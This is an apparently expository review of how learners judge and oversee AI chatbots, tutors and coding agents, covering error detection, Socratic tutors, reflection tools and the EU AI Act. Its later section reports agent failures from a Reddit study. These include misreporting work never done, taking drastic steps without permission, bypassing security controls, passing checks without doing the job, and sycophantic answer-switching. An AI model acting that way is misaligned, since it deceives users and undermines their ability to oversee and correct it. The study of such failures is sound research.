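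Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for using it well. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the institute where Li works. Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

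Some people may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but the large drop in scores suggests that most did not. The design was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Participants who knew less statistics beforehand had a larger drop in accuracy when they encountered errors. Non-native English speakers and participants with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Stevens doesn't give separate detection rates for people who knew more and less statistics, so the study doesn't show how many fewer errors beginners caught.

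A study of children gives more direct evidence that knowledge helps people spot errors. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary pupils judged mathematics answers from a robot running on ChatGPT. Most could tell right answers from wrong ones, and pupils who could solve a question themselves were better at spotting a wrong answer to it. The children may have done better than the adults partly because they were asked to judge the answers, while the adults were trying to learn statistics and had to think of doubting the chatbot on their own.

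Actual knowledge helps people judge an AI's answers more than feeling knowledgeable does. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. When its first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer, as were those who reported greater familiarity. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), some people used an assistant that was set up to answer questions about videos incorrectly. Their accuracy fell considerably, but they were about as confident as everyone else.

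Learners can also trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer. This happened more often than following an incorrect suggestion, and the paper concludes that students did not over-rely on AI. The counts can't establish that, because even a student who believed everything ChatGPT said would rarely be misled if ChatGPT was nearly always right.

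### Why a wrong answer can look right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A student makes an error of commission when she copies a wrong formula because the chatbot supplied it. She makes an error of omission when she asks the chatbot to find flaws in her essay and misses one because the chatbot did not mention it.

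Chatbots' fluent writing also makes their mistakes harder to notice. People who misunderstand a topic often write about it unclearly, but a chatbot can explain standard deviation wrongly in the same clear, confident prose it uses to explain it correctly. Readers therefore can't use clarity as a sign of understanding, which works fairly well with human authors.

Fluency also affects how well people think they understand what they have read. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research by Koriat and Bjork, from long before chatbots, in which people became strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. A fluent but incorrect explanation can therefore lead a student to accept a wrong answer and overestimate how well she understands the material.

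Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is not a reliable way to check its answer. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) warns that a model may apologise and change its answer just to be agreeable, and that models sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure. A student therefore can't tell from the change alone which answer is correct.

If length and eloquence help to hide errors, plainer answers should make them easier to find. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested this with a less wordy chatbot. Learners got better at detecting errors in logic, but they did not consult other resources more often. Brevity therefore seems to help when the flaw is visible in the answer itself, but to catch a wrong fact, a learner usually has to know the right one or look it up.

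The same team tried a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning that never varies can make people less trusting overall (lower bias, in the terms of the earlier example), but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (higher sensitivity).

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review, argues that fluent output may be most persuasive to the learners who know least. It recommends giving students repeated practice with a mixture of outputs that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason. Students would also need an independent way to check the outputs, such as running a test or reading the documentation. Because the teacher would know which outputs were wrong, the exercises could measure students' sensitivity to errors as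 well as train it.

### Who decides to check

Even someone who could find an error has to decide that looking for it is worth the effort. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of real tasks from 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants said they had thought critically in about 59% of these tasks, which mostly meant making sure the AI's response was good enough.

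For each task, participants rated three kinds of confidence on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of having thought critically. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output with about 36% higher odds. Participants' general trust in AI made no significant difference once the statistical model included these ratings.

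These are self-reports, and people may not remember or recognise their own critical thinking. The survey also can't show whether confidence in the AI leads people to check less, or whether people who check carefully lose confidence because they find mistakes. Skipping checks can be reasonable if the task is easy and little depends on it, which may be true of the participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and never thought about checking it. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the outputs were right, so they can't say how often people's confidence in the AI was misplaced.

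Participants gave reasons besides trust for not thinking critically. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota to meet. Eleven said that checking was somebody else's job. Fifty-eight said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. Urging this last group to be more sceptical would do little good, because they still wouldn't know what was wrong.

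Lee and colleagues also repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning about industrial automation. If machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need to handle them. Learners may never have had that practice, and the debugging gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests how this could happen.

Rare errors are also hard to stay alert for. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on answers to statistics exams and found at least one error in about 7% of cases. A student who checked every piece of feedback would usually find nothing wrong, and might sensibly decide that checking was a waste of time. If she caught errors at the rate Li and colleagues measured, she would catch about one of the seven mistakes in every hundred pieces of feedback.

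The paper's figures imply that the feedback was wrong about 2.6% of the time when the student's answer was correct, but about 11% when the answer was incorrect. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But if this gap persists, students will get wrong feedback most often on the questions they couldn't answer, where they are least able to recognise it.

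## Do reflection prompts and withheld answers return control to the learner?

Learners often don't state the criteria for a good answer, and they miss many of an AI's mistakes. Developers have tried to solve both problems by designing some tools to make learners stop and think about an answer and others to withhold it.

A tool returns control to a student only if it leaves her a decision that the AI would otherwise have made. Making her work harder doesn't necessarily do this. To help her learn, the tool also has to make her better at the task, or at judging results, once it is gone. Researchers have seldom tested what learners can do afterwards.

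### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by hiding the advice until they have committed to an answer. In research on AI advice, the idea goes back to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that it can reduce overreliance. If Omar had to write down one essay question before the chatbot suggested any, he would at least have something to compare its suggestions with.

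Citing Buçinca's work, Yueling Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* that measures such as reflection prompts and withheld answers can add mental demands, undermine motivation and interrupt the task.

Other designs put the pause after the answer. Yueling Fan and colleagues describe Thinking-box, a tool by Park and colleagues that attaches checkpoints to individual sentences in a chatbot's reply, based on common ways information gets distorted. People who used it examined the replies more deliberately and missed fewer distortions than people with a baseline version. The checkpoints are more specific than the uncertainty that Li and colleagues' chatbot expressed in every answer, because they show readers where to look. But because the software selects the sentences to check, a student might trust the rest and get little practice at deciding what to check.

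Yueling Fan and colleagues also cite a study of high-school students and a social robot. The students noticed flawed arguments more often when the robot expressed uncertainty, but they still trusted its solution too much.

A tool can also intervene before the AI starts working. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 20 mechanical designers who used software that generates designs from a list of requirements. Some worked with a support agent, which used strategies such as asking what they intended. These designers produced more feasible designs than those without support. According to Yueling Fan and colleagues, the agents led them to consider factors they had overlooked and to revise what they had told the software.

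This comes close to returning goal-setting to the user, because a designer who remembers an overlooked requirement has to decide what to do about it. But the experiment used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person behind the scenes plays the part of the software, and a person may ask better questions than an AI agent would. The result also concerns only designs made with support, so it doesn't show whether the designers would ask themselves the same questions next time.

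Questions seem to work better when they come with some guidance. In a lab study reported in *Thinking Assistants* (2023), chatbots that combined questions with guidance encouraged more critical thinking than chatbots that only asked questions or only gave advice. A beginner may not know how to answer "What are your criteria?", but she can respond to a question that mentions two criteria historians often use.

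Teachers can also require reflection without changing the chatbot. Song, Alias and Jamaludin (2026), in *Heutagogy and generative AI*, compared data science students who had to critique and reflect on AI output with students taught conventionally. The first group reported a greater improvement in how they regulated their thinking. But the study was a quasi-experiment and measured regulation with a questionnaire, and students who spent a course practising reflection may just have learned to describe themselves as reflective.

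### Withholding the answer

Several AI companies offer study modes, in which a chatbot guides students with questions and hints instead of answering straight away. The most useful evidence on this approach comes from tutors that researchers built for their own courses, and these tutors may behave differently from the companies' products.

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one AI tutor in an introductory Python course at an American university. All four had guardrails, or rules that stopped them from giving complete solutions. Two could only ask guiding questions (the Socratic method), and two gave short, direct explanations. One tutor of each type could see the problem and the student's code, while the other could see only the chat. The researchers assigned students to the tutors at random and analysed the results of 132 who wrote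 one short program and corrected two others.

Students rated the Socratic tutor that could see their code lowest for help in completing the tasks, at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.12 to 4.27 for the other three tutors. They rated the Socratic tutor that couldn't see their code much higher, although they had to send it about 11 messages per problem, roughly twice as many as with the others. Perhaps they resented questions from a tutor that could evidently see what was wrong.

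Eastwood and colleagues found no sign that the least popular tutor taught well. After the tasks, they asked students to find one of the errors again and explain how to fix it. The group with that tutor gave the lowest proportion of full explanations. It also had the highest share of students who turned to another chatbot, at 23% (seven out of 30), compared with 9–15% in the other groups. Both results could be due to chance. The researchers excluded students who had never used the assigned tutor, so the sample probably leaves out some of those who disliked it most.

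Earlier findings on Socratic tutors are mixed. Eastwood and colleagues cite a study by Tran and colleagues in which slower, Socratic conversations produced larger learning gains, especially for students who knew less to begin with. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Blasco and Charisi's finding that students rated a Socratic tutor as less helpful than direct help and learned no more from it. The restricted chatbot in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues prevented a loss on the exam but produced no gain.

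Students can also get around a tutor that withholds answers. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics instructor describes building a Socratic chatbot for about 15 students. The instructor found it excellent for students willing to engage with it but useless for those who just wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

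Teachers don't always want the AI to withhold answers either. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) reports on a pilot project that let schoolteachers write the instructions for their students' AI conversations. Only 19.6% of the instructions told the AI not to give direct answers. About 59% included some form of scaffolding, such as step-by-step guidance.

### When students can switch off the guardrails

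Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave students an AI tutor that explained programming concepts without giving code. Once students had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button to get a full answer. The researchers introduced the tutor for one week of a large programming course in Australasia, and 885 students completed at least one of the three problems.

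Half the students (440) pressed the button for at least one problem, and 122, or 14%, pressed it for all three. Those 122 averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for everyone else. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were about twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press the button every time. The reasons students gave included difficulty with the problem, lack of time, weak self-control and curiosity.

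The exam averages don't show that seeing solutions harmed anyone's learning, since struggling students had more reason to look. Students who looked at one or two solutions did no worse than those who looked at none. Time pressure mattered less than the students' explanations might suggest. About half of the students used the button, whether they started on the last day or several days earlier.

This study supports a milder claim than the one Hou and colleagues cite it for, that students go elsewhere when a tutor "only asks and never helps". Kapoor's tutor did help, by explaining concepts, and students who pressed the button stayed in the approved program. Their teachers had told them they were welcome to use it. The instructions for the first problem even told students to ask the tutor to write the code, which its guardrails prevented, so some may have pressed the button just to complete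 that step.

Half the students in the study also left the guardrails on, even though they were allowed to bypass them with a button. A single rule would have suited either these students or those who used the button, but not both. The groups were not fixed, since most students who used the button worked on at least one problem without it.

### Help that depends on what the learner does

Hou and colleagues define metacognitive demand as what the learner has to decide, state or judge before getting help, and argue that designers of AI tutors confuse it with how much of the work the tutor does. A tutor that withholds answers does less of the work, but it doesn't necessarily make the learner decide anything. A tutor could also write an entire program and still require the learner to make the important choices first.

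Their proposal, "preserved metacognitive demand", is that the tutor should keep the demand on the learner roughly constant and vary how much work it does according to how much help she turns out to need. Under this approach, a chatbot could write all 1,500 words of Ruth's essay, but only after she had chosen a question and said what the essay had to prove.

To test this, Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, a website for learning to program, with three tutors based on the same language model. The answering tutor responds fully and writes code on request. The questioning tutor asks the learner to settle each open decision and never makes its questions easier. The adaptive tutor also starts with a question. It gives more help when the learner doesn't use what it has offered, and returns to the lightest help as soon as she does.

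One task was to write a bus fare calculator. An adult pays $1.40, travelling at peak times adds $0.30, and a stored-value card takes off $0.20. The instructions deliberately leave some decisions open, such as whether to apply the card discount before or after the peak surcharge.

Suppose Nadia asks for the program without deciding which adjustment comes first. The answering tutor writes it and mentions that it applied the discount last. The questioning tutor asks her which adjustment comes first and whether the order matters, and if she doesn't know, it asks again in different words. The adaptive tutor increases its support step by step. These illustrations are based on Hou and colleagues' descriptions.

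| Level | What the adaptive tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the decision and points to where the answer can be found | "Look at the surcharge and the discount. Which comes first, and does it change the fare?" |
| 2 | Asks the same question with a specific hint | "Work out an adult's peak fare with a card, once in each order." |
| 3 | Works through a smaller problem and asks her to apply it to her own | "You have $10, earn $3 and spend $2. You end up with $11 in either order. What does that tell you about the fare?" |
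| Concession | Makes this one decision, explains it and writes the code | "I'll add the surcharge first. The order makes no difference here." |

The rule for moving between levels is:

- next level = 1, if Nadia's reply resolves the difficulty
- next level = current level + 1, if the tutor has given help and her reply doesn't resolve it
- next level = current level, in other cases, such as when she asks a simple factual question

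After conceding, the tutor still leaves the remaining decisions to the learner. Hou and colleagues say that it asks three times before conceding, but their printed instructions tell it to concede after two attempts, so it is unclear exactly how long learners had to persist.

The order of the surcharge and the discount is also an odd choice of example, because it makes no difference to the fare:

1.40 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 1.40 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.50

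The order would matter if the card took off 10% instead, since the fare would be $1.53 with the surcharge first and $1.56 with the discount first. As the task stands, Nadia might learn some arithmetic from the question, but her answer gives her no control over what the program does. Other open decisions do matter. For example, if she treats exactly 9:00 as peak time, adults who travel then will pay 30 cents more. A tutor has to ask about decisions like this one to return any control.

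### What happened with the three tutors

The 131 adults in the analysis each completed three programming tasks, one with each tutor, and the order of the tutors varied. Another 31 people started the study but weren't included, mostly because they didn't finish all the tasks.

| Measure | Answering tutor | Questioning tutor | Adaptive tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
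| Frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave away the full answer, as Hou and colleagues count it | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

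People reported putting as much effort into their approach with the adaptive tutor as with the questioning tutor, and more than with the answering tutor. They didn't find the tasks any more complex. They named the adaptive tutor most often when asked which one had made them think hardest.

People still delegated despite the extra demand. They asked the adaptive tutor to build something about as often as they asked the answering tutor, and the adaptive tutor wrote more code. These results support Hou and colleagues' central claim that a tutor can do a lot of the work and still require the learner to think.

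After each task, people rated the adaptive tutor as more frustrating than the answering tutor but less frustrating than the questioning one. When asked at the end which tutor was the most frustrating, however, 40 people each chose the adaptive and questioning tutors.

The figures for full answers overstate the difference between the answering tutor and the adaptive one. For the answering tutor, Hou and colleagues counted sessions in which it produced a complete program. For the other two tutors, they counted sessions that triggered a safety rule, which released help if a learner said she was giving up or had gone through a set number of rounds. By that count, the adaptive tutor gave the full answer in only one session in 16, but it wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did. The two tutors therefore differed more in what learners had to do before getting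 a program than in whether they got one.

People also left many of the questions unanswered. The learner's next message resolved the difficulty only 37% of the time after the adaptive tutor's first question, and 22% after its third. Even when learners explained their reasoning, the tutor later had to settle about 30% of the decisions that were still open. The tutor kept asking people to decide, which is how Hou and colleagues define demand, but it couldn't make them decide.

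### When should the tutor step back?

A human tutor usually reduces help when a student answers correctly, but learners in this experiment often pasted in a new plan, said they were fine or asked for code instead of answering. Hou and colleagues therefore examined 515 occasions when the adaptive tutor had returned to its lightest help, and checked whether the tutor later had to make the open decisions itself.

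When the learner's message concerned the decision the tutor had asked about, the tutor later made 29% of the open decisions, compared with 40% when it didn't. The message's length and depth seemed to matter less than its topic. After learners simply said that they were fine, the tutor made only 20% of the open decisions, fewer than after a full explanation.

Hou and colleagues' measure can't establish their conclusion that a tutor can safely step back after any message about the right decision. The tutor settled a decision only if the learner kept needing help with it. A learner who said "it's fine" and stopped asking would look like a success whether she had understood or lost interest.

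The experiment didn't measure learning, because it included no test without a tutor. Everyone in the analysis had completed every task, so the researchers couldn't compare success rates. Participants reported understanding their solution better with the adaptive tutor (3.66 out of 5) than with the questioning one (3.40), but the adaptive tutor's advantage over the answering one could have been due to chance. Hou and colleagues propose using CoMeT throughout a course and then testing students without it.

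Such a test might find no gain. Hou and colleagues call a study by Bassner and colleagues the closest to their own. In that study, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that couldn't write code both raised scores on a programming task, but neither group gained more knowledge than people without AI.

### A second AI that comments on the first

ChatWise is a browser extension that comments on how a student is using ChatGPT, without changing ChatGPT's answers. If she asks for a list of options, for example, it might ask what she has already considered and hopes to achieve. Yueling Fan and colleagues, whose team developed it, had 18 graduate students at a European technical university use ChatGPT for a writing or programming task, first without ChatWise and then with it. They analysed 185 of the students' prompts with the comments that followed, and asked the students to redesign the tool.

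From this they distinguish three kinds of agency:

- **Task agency** is authority over the direction, order and pace of the work. Ruth uses it when she decides to write a rough draft before settling her question.
- **Cognitive agency** is authority over which thinking to do oneself and which to delegate. Ruth uses it when she decides to work out the best objection to her theory without help.
- **Interaction agency** is authority over how the AI takes part, including when it comments, how visible the comments are and whether she can correct it.

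The distinction is useful because a tool can increase one kind of agency while reducing another. If ChatWise made Ruth write down her own idea before every prompt, it might protect her cognitive agency. But it would slow down her work and take away her choice about when to reflect, which would reduce the other two kinds of agency.

Students' next prompts tended to fit ChatWise's advice when they were clarifying the task, explaining what they already thought or outlining a solution. They tended to bypass it when they wanted complete code, a full draft or a small change to wording or format. A student who asks for a full draft instead of following the advice may be skipping the thinking that the assignment was meant to require, but one who only wants to fix a heading loses nothing by ignoring it.

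ChatWise couldn't always distinguish these cases. One student had already solved a programming problem and wanted ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error, but ChatWise displayed a red warning about direct assistance. Another followed its advice to break a problem into smaller steps, but ChatWise still treated the requests for each step as too direct. Other students found ChatWise helpful, including one who said it helped them "snap out of autopilot mode".

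Timing was a problem too. ChatWise commented after the student had sent a prompt, when ChatGPT's answer might already be on the screen. Three students said they were less motivated to reflect once they had a ready-made solution, and in 10 of the 17 individual redesigns, the advice came before the prompt was sent. Students also complained that the comments covered the text they were working on or disappeared before they had time to use them.

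Yueling Fan and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a paradox and ask who regulates the regulator. A tool meant to protect a student's agency has to determine when she should reflect, on what, and which requests delegate too much. By Borchers and colleagues' test, ChatWise could initiate reflection and students could veto it by ignoring the comment, but they had no way to correct the tool when its assessment of them was wrong.

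If students could dismiss, postpone or correct the comments, they would have more authority over the tool, but those who most need to reflect could avoid doing so. This brings back the earlier dispute about paternalism. As a compromise, a teacher could reserve a few decisions for the student, such as choosing the question, and leave the rest of the advice optional. The paradox would remain, but the teacher could explain and defend her choice of decisions to the class.

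The evidence from ChatWise is preliminary. The students had backgrounds in AI, human-computer interaction or learning analytics, so they may have been unusually willing to discuss such a tool. The records can't show that ChatWise caused any change in their prompts, because the students were also reading ChatGPT's answers. Yueling Fan and colleagues did not measure what the students learned or test the redesigns.

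### Why one average is four times another

A meta-analysis seems to support a much more optimistic answer. Achuthan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and learner autonomy*, pooled the results of 32 studies with 3,029 participants. Each study compared students who had some form of AI support with a control group. The tools included chatbots, adaptive textbooks and systems that gave feedback based on students' data.

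The results are in Hedges' g, which is almost the same as Cohen's d but corrects for small samples. I² is the share of the variation between results beyond what chance would produce.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall self-regulation | 11 | 1.61 | 0.14 to 3.09 | 99% |
| Cognitive and metacognitive regulation | 10 | 0.38 | 0.22 to 0.53 | 31% |
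| Motivation and emotion | 6 | 0.51 | 0.16 to 0.85 | 56% |
| Behaviour, such as managing time | 6 | 0.91 | −1.05 to 2.87 | 98% |
| Learning outcomes | 7 | 0.35 | 0.04 to 0.66 | 69% |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.61 means the average student with AI support regulates her learning better than about 95% of students without it. For an effect of 0.38, the figure is about 65%.

The overall figure for self-regulation pools one total score from each of 11 studies, while the smaller figure for metacognition pools 29 results from ten studies that measured particular skills, such as planning and monitoring. The metacognitive figure isn't a component of the overall one, and the two can differ just because the studies behind them differ. The gap between them therefore doesn't establish that AI does much less for metacognition than for self-regulation as a whole.

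Adding several skills into one total can increase an effect somewhat, because random variation in the separate scores partly cancels out. Suppose AI improves each of three skills by 0.38 standard deviations, and the skills correlate at 0.5. The effect on the total would be

3 × 0.38 / √(3 + 6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

That is still far below 1.61, so the way totals work can't explain most of the gap.

A better explanation is that a few extreme results pushed up the average. Results vary so much across the 11 studies that the estimated standard deviation of their true effects is about 2.5. Taken at face value, this means roughly a quarter of such tools would make self-regulation worse. Removing a single study can reduce the average from 1.61 to 0.91. Achuthan nevertheless concludes that no study had a disproportionate influence.

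In the overall results, two of three statistical tests also found signs of publication bias, which can arise when studies with large effects are more likely to be published. The metacognitive results vary much less and show no clear sign of this bias, so their estimate of 0.38 is more trustworthy.

Even that estimate needs care because, as Achuthan notes, research on self-regulation relies mostly on what students say about themselves. A student who has used a planning tool for a month may agree that she sets goals before studying, even if the tool set them for her. Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire whether she or the tool set the goals unless it asks who made the decisions, and they can't learn from it what she would do without the tool.

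The results for the phases of self-regulation are similar. The effect was 0.47 on forethought, which includes setting goals and planning, and 0.28 on self-reflection. The forethought figure may be wrong, though. When Achuthan removed one study at a time, the recalculated averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. These are all below 0.47, but such averages should normally fall on both sides of the original.

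Achuthan also argues that better regulation led to better learning, on the grounds that AI support improved both. But the tool could have raised test scores by explaining the material more clearly and, separately, led students to say that they plan more.

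## What does it take to oversee an AI that works on its own?

An AI agent's work is harder to check than a chatbot's answer, because the result depends on dozens of steps and choices that the user may never have seen.

Amira, a second-year computing student, is building an app for a food bank. The food bank throws away spoiled food every week, so she asks a coding agent for a stock list that helps volunteers "hand out the oldest food first". She tells it to write tests and keep working until they all pass. For the next hour the agent plans the app, sets up a database, writes the program, runs it and fixes it. Early choices shape later ones, and agents can take actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending emails.

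People increasingly let AI work on its own. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, cite an Anthropic analysis in which users of the coding agent Claude Code delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August. They point out that people who delegate a task also hand over discretion about how to do it, because a short instruction can't cover every choice.

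### Four conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. Oversight in this sense begins after somebody has set the goal. The EDPS had in mind systems that make decisions about other people, such as who gets a benefit or a loan. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, so a student project needs less of it than a welfare system.

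In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a person overseeing an AI can reduce risks. They conclude that the person needs epistemic access to the situation, causal power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment. Each condition depends on metacognition.

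Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system, the risk and the possible remedies to choose the right action. Amira doesn't have to understand every line of code, but she has to recognise when she understands too little to approve it. Explanations don't always help. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some of them with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became less accurate.

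An overseer has causal power if she can change what the system does or its consequences. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Amira can stop her agent at any moment, but she has to judge when her own opinion is better than the agent's choice. The people who labelled photographs for Fügener and colleagues often got a similar judgement wrong.

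Having a choice may also affect how much people feel they know. In an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one, according to *Don't blame me* (2026).

Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Following an agent's log for an hour is dull too, so Amira has to notice when she is scrolling without reading. Sterz and colleagues suggest that training could help overseers recognise such lapses sooner. When EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with the ability to override the system, which is nearly the same as causal power and leaves out attention, although EDPS discusses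 distraction elsewhere.

Finally, the overseer has to want to do the job properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to people on welfare. According to the EDPS, the staff who reviewed the notices could in theory have overridden them, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many approved notices without reviewing them properly. Amira has a conflict too, because she wants to finish by Friday and is also the only person who can decide that the app isn't ready. To oversee the AI well, she has to notice if her goal changes from helping the food bank to getting every test to pass.

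### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems.

Sterz and colleagues match the duties to understand the system with epistemic access, and the duties to override and stop it with causal power and self-control. The law has little equivalent to fitting intentions, because it focuses on what people do. They also point out that Article 14 mentions a system's output but not its input. An agent's input includes the user's instruction, which is where Amira's project goes wrong.

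The EU AI Act classes educational AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, or detecting misconduct in tests, according to the wording reproduced by Media and Learning (2026). The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that AI systems in education may determine the course of a person's education and working life. Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025) describe the category too broadly in *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI* when they write that it includes most AI-mediated learning tools.

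Nadia's tutor could be on the list, because evaluating outcomes includes using the results to steer a student's learning. Amira's coding agent probably isn't. If the tutor is on the list, the school must assign someone to oversee it, presumably a teacher, and the law gives Nadia no role. Schools have time to prepare, because an EU regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for the group that includes education will apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

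Viberg and colleagues make a stronger case that researchers have hardly studied what oversight means in learning. An employer can look for an overseer who already meets the four conditions, but a school has to help students meet them. Viberg and colleagues think learners need support to build competence, to see themselves as having agency and to resist "the path of least resistance". They recommend tools that separate the learner's contributions from the AI's and track the learner's growth. Their article is an editorial and does not test these ideas.

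### How agents fail and what users notice

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed categories by reading posts, then used a language model to classify the whole collection. They found 6,623 reports of "agentic delegation failures" in 4,367 posts. In these failures, an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They excluded tasks the agent wasn't capable of doing. Their taxonomy has 23 types of failure in seven groups.

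| Group | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or plans | It does something other than the plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misreporting | It reports a change that it never made | 17.3% |
| Misjudging its authority | It takes a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
| Poor social conduct | It states a wrong answer with confidence | 6.8% |
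| Exposing information | It reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Passing a check without doing the job | It marks support requests as resolved too early | 1.9% |

These shares describe what people chose to post about, and much of the discussion was about coding. To estimate how common each type is, Mittal and colleagues showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents and asked whether something similar had happened to them. Each person judged five of the 23 types.

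The types of failure that users rated as most serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. They included bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without asking. The correlation doesn't prove that the most harmful failures are the least visible, because people may have rated a failure as more serious because it was hidden. But if serious failures do tend to be hidden, an overseer can't learn much from how often she has seen them. Only four of 17 people said that an agent had passed a check without doing the real job, but others may have had this happen without noticing.

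Users' memory of failures is also unreliable. Only 36 of the 73 users described a specific delegation failure before they were shown any scenarios. Thirteen of the 16 people later asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than people who had not, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned to handle it, or may have seen only milder cases.

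In the long term, the users most often responded by changing their instructions, which made up 36% of the measures they described. They tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand after it had misreported something. One user examined every change an agent had made, discarded them all and redid the repair. That user now reviews the changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary. Supervising an agent can take longer than doing the work, and one Reddit user complained that it took several times longer.

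Most of the 73 worked in software engineering or research and used agents often. Beginners like Amira would probably notice less.

### An app that passes every test

Amira's agent reports that all 40 tests have passed. She reads a few, and they look sensible. One test adds three items delivered on different days and checks that the earliest delivery is at the top of the list. On 10 March the volunteers open the app.

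| Item | Delivered | Use by | Position in the app | Position that would prevent waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinned beans | 2 March | In two years | 1 | 3 |
| Bread | 8 March | 12 March | 2 | 2 |
| Yoghurt | 9 March | 11 March | 3 | 1 |

Amira used "oldest" to mean closest to spoiling, but the agent built an app that treats it as longest in stock, which is also a reasonable reading. As a result, the app lists the food in the wrong order. Volunteers hand out the beans, and two days later they throw away the yoghurt.

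A test runs a program on a chosen example and compares the result with the expected one. The agent based the tests on the same reading of "oldest" as the program, so they could only confirm that the two matched. A formal proof is stronger than a test, because it can show that a program meets a requirement for every possible input. It could establish that, for any items a and b in Amira's app:

if a is above b, then delivered(a) ≤ delivered(b)

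But the food bank needs an app in which:

if a is above b, then use-by(a) ≤ use-by(b)

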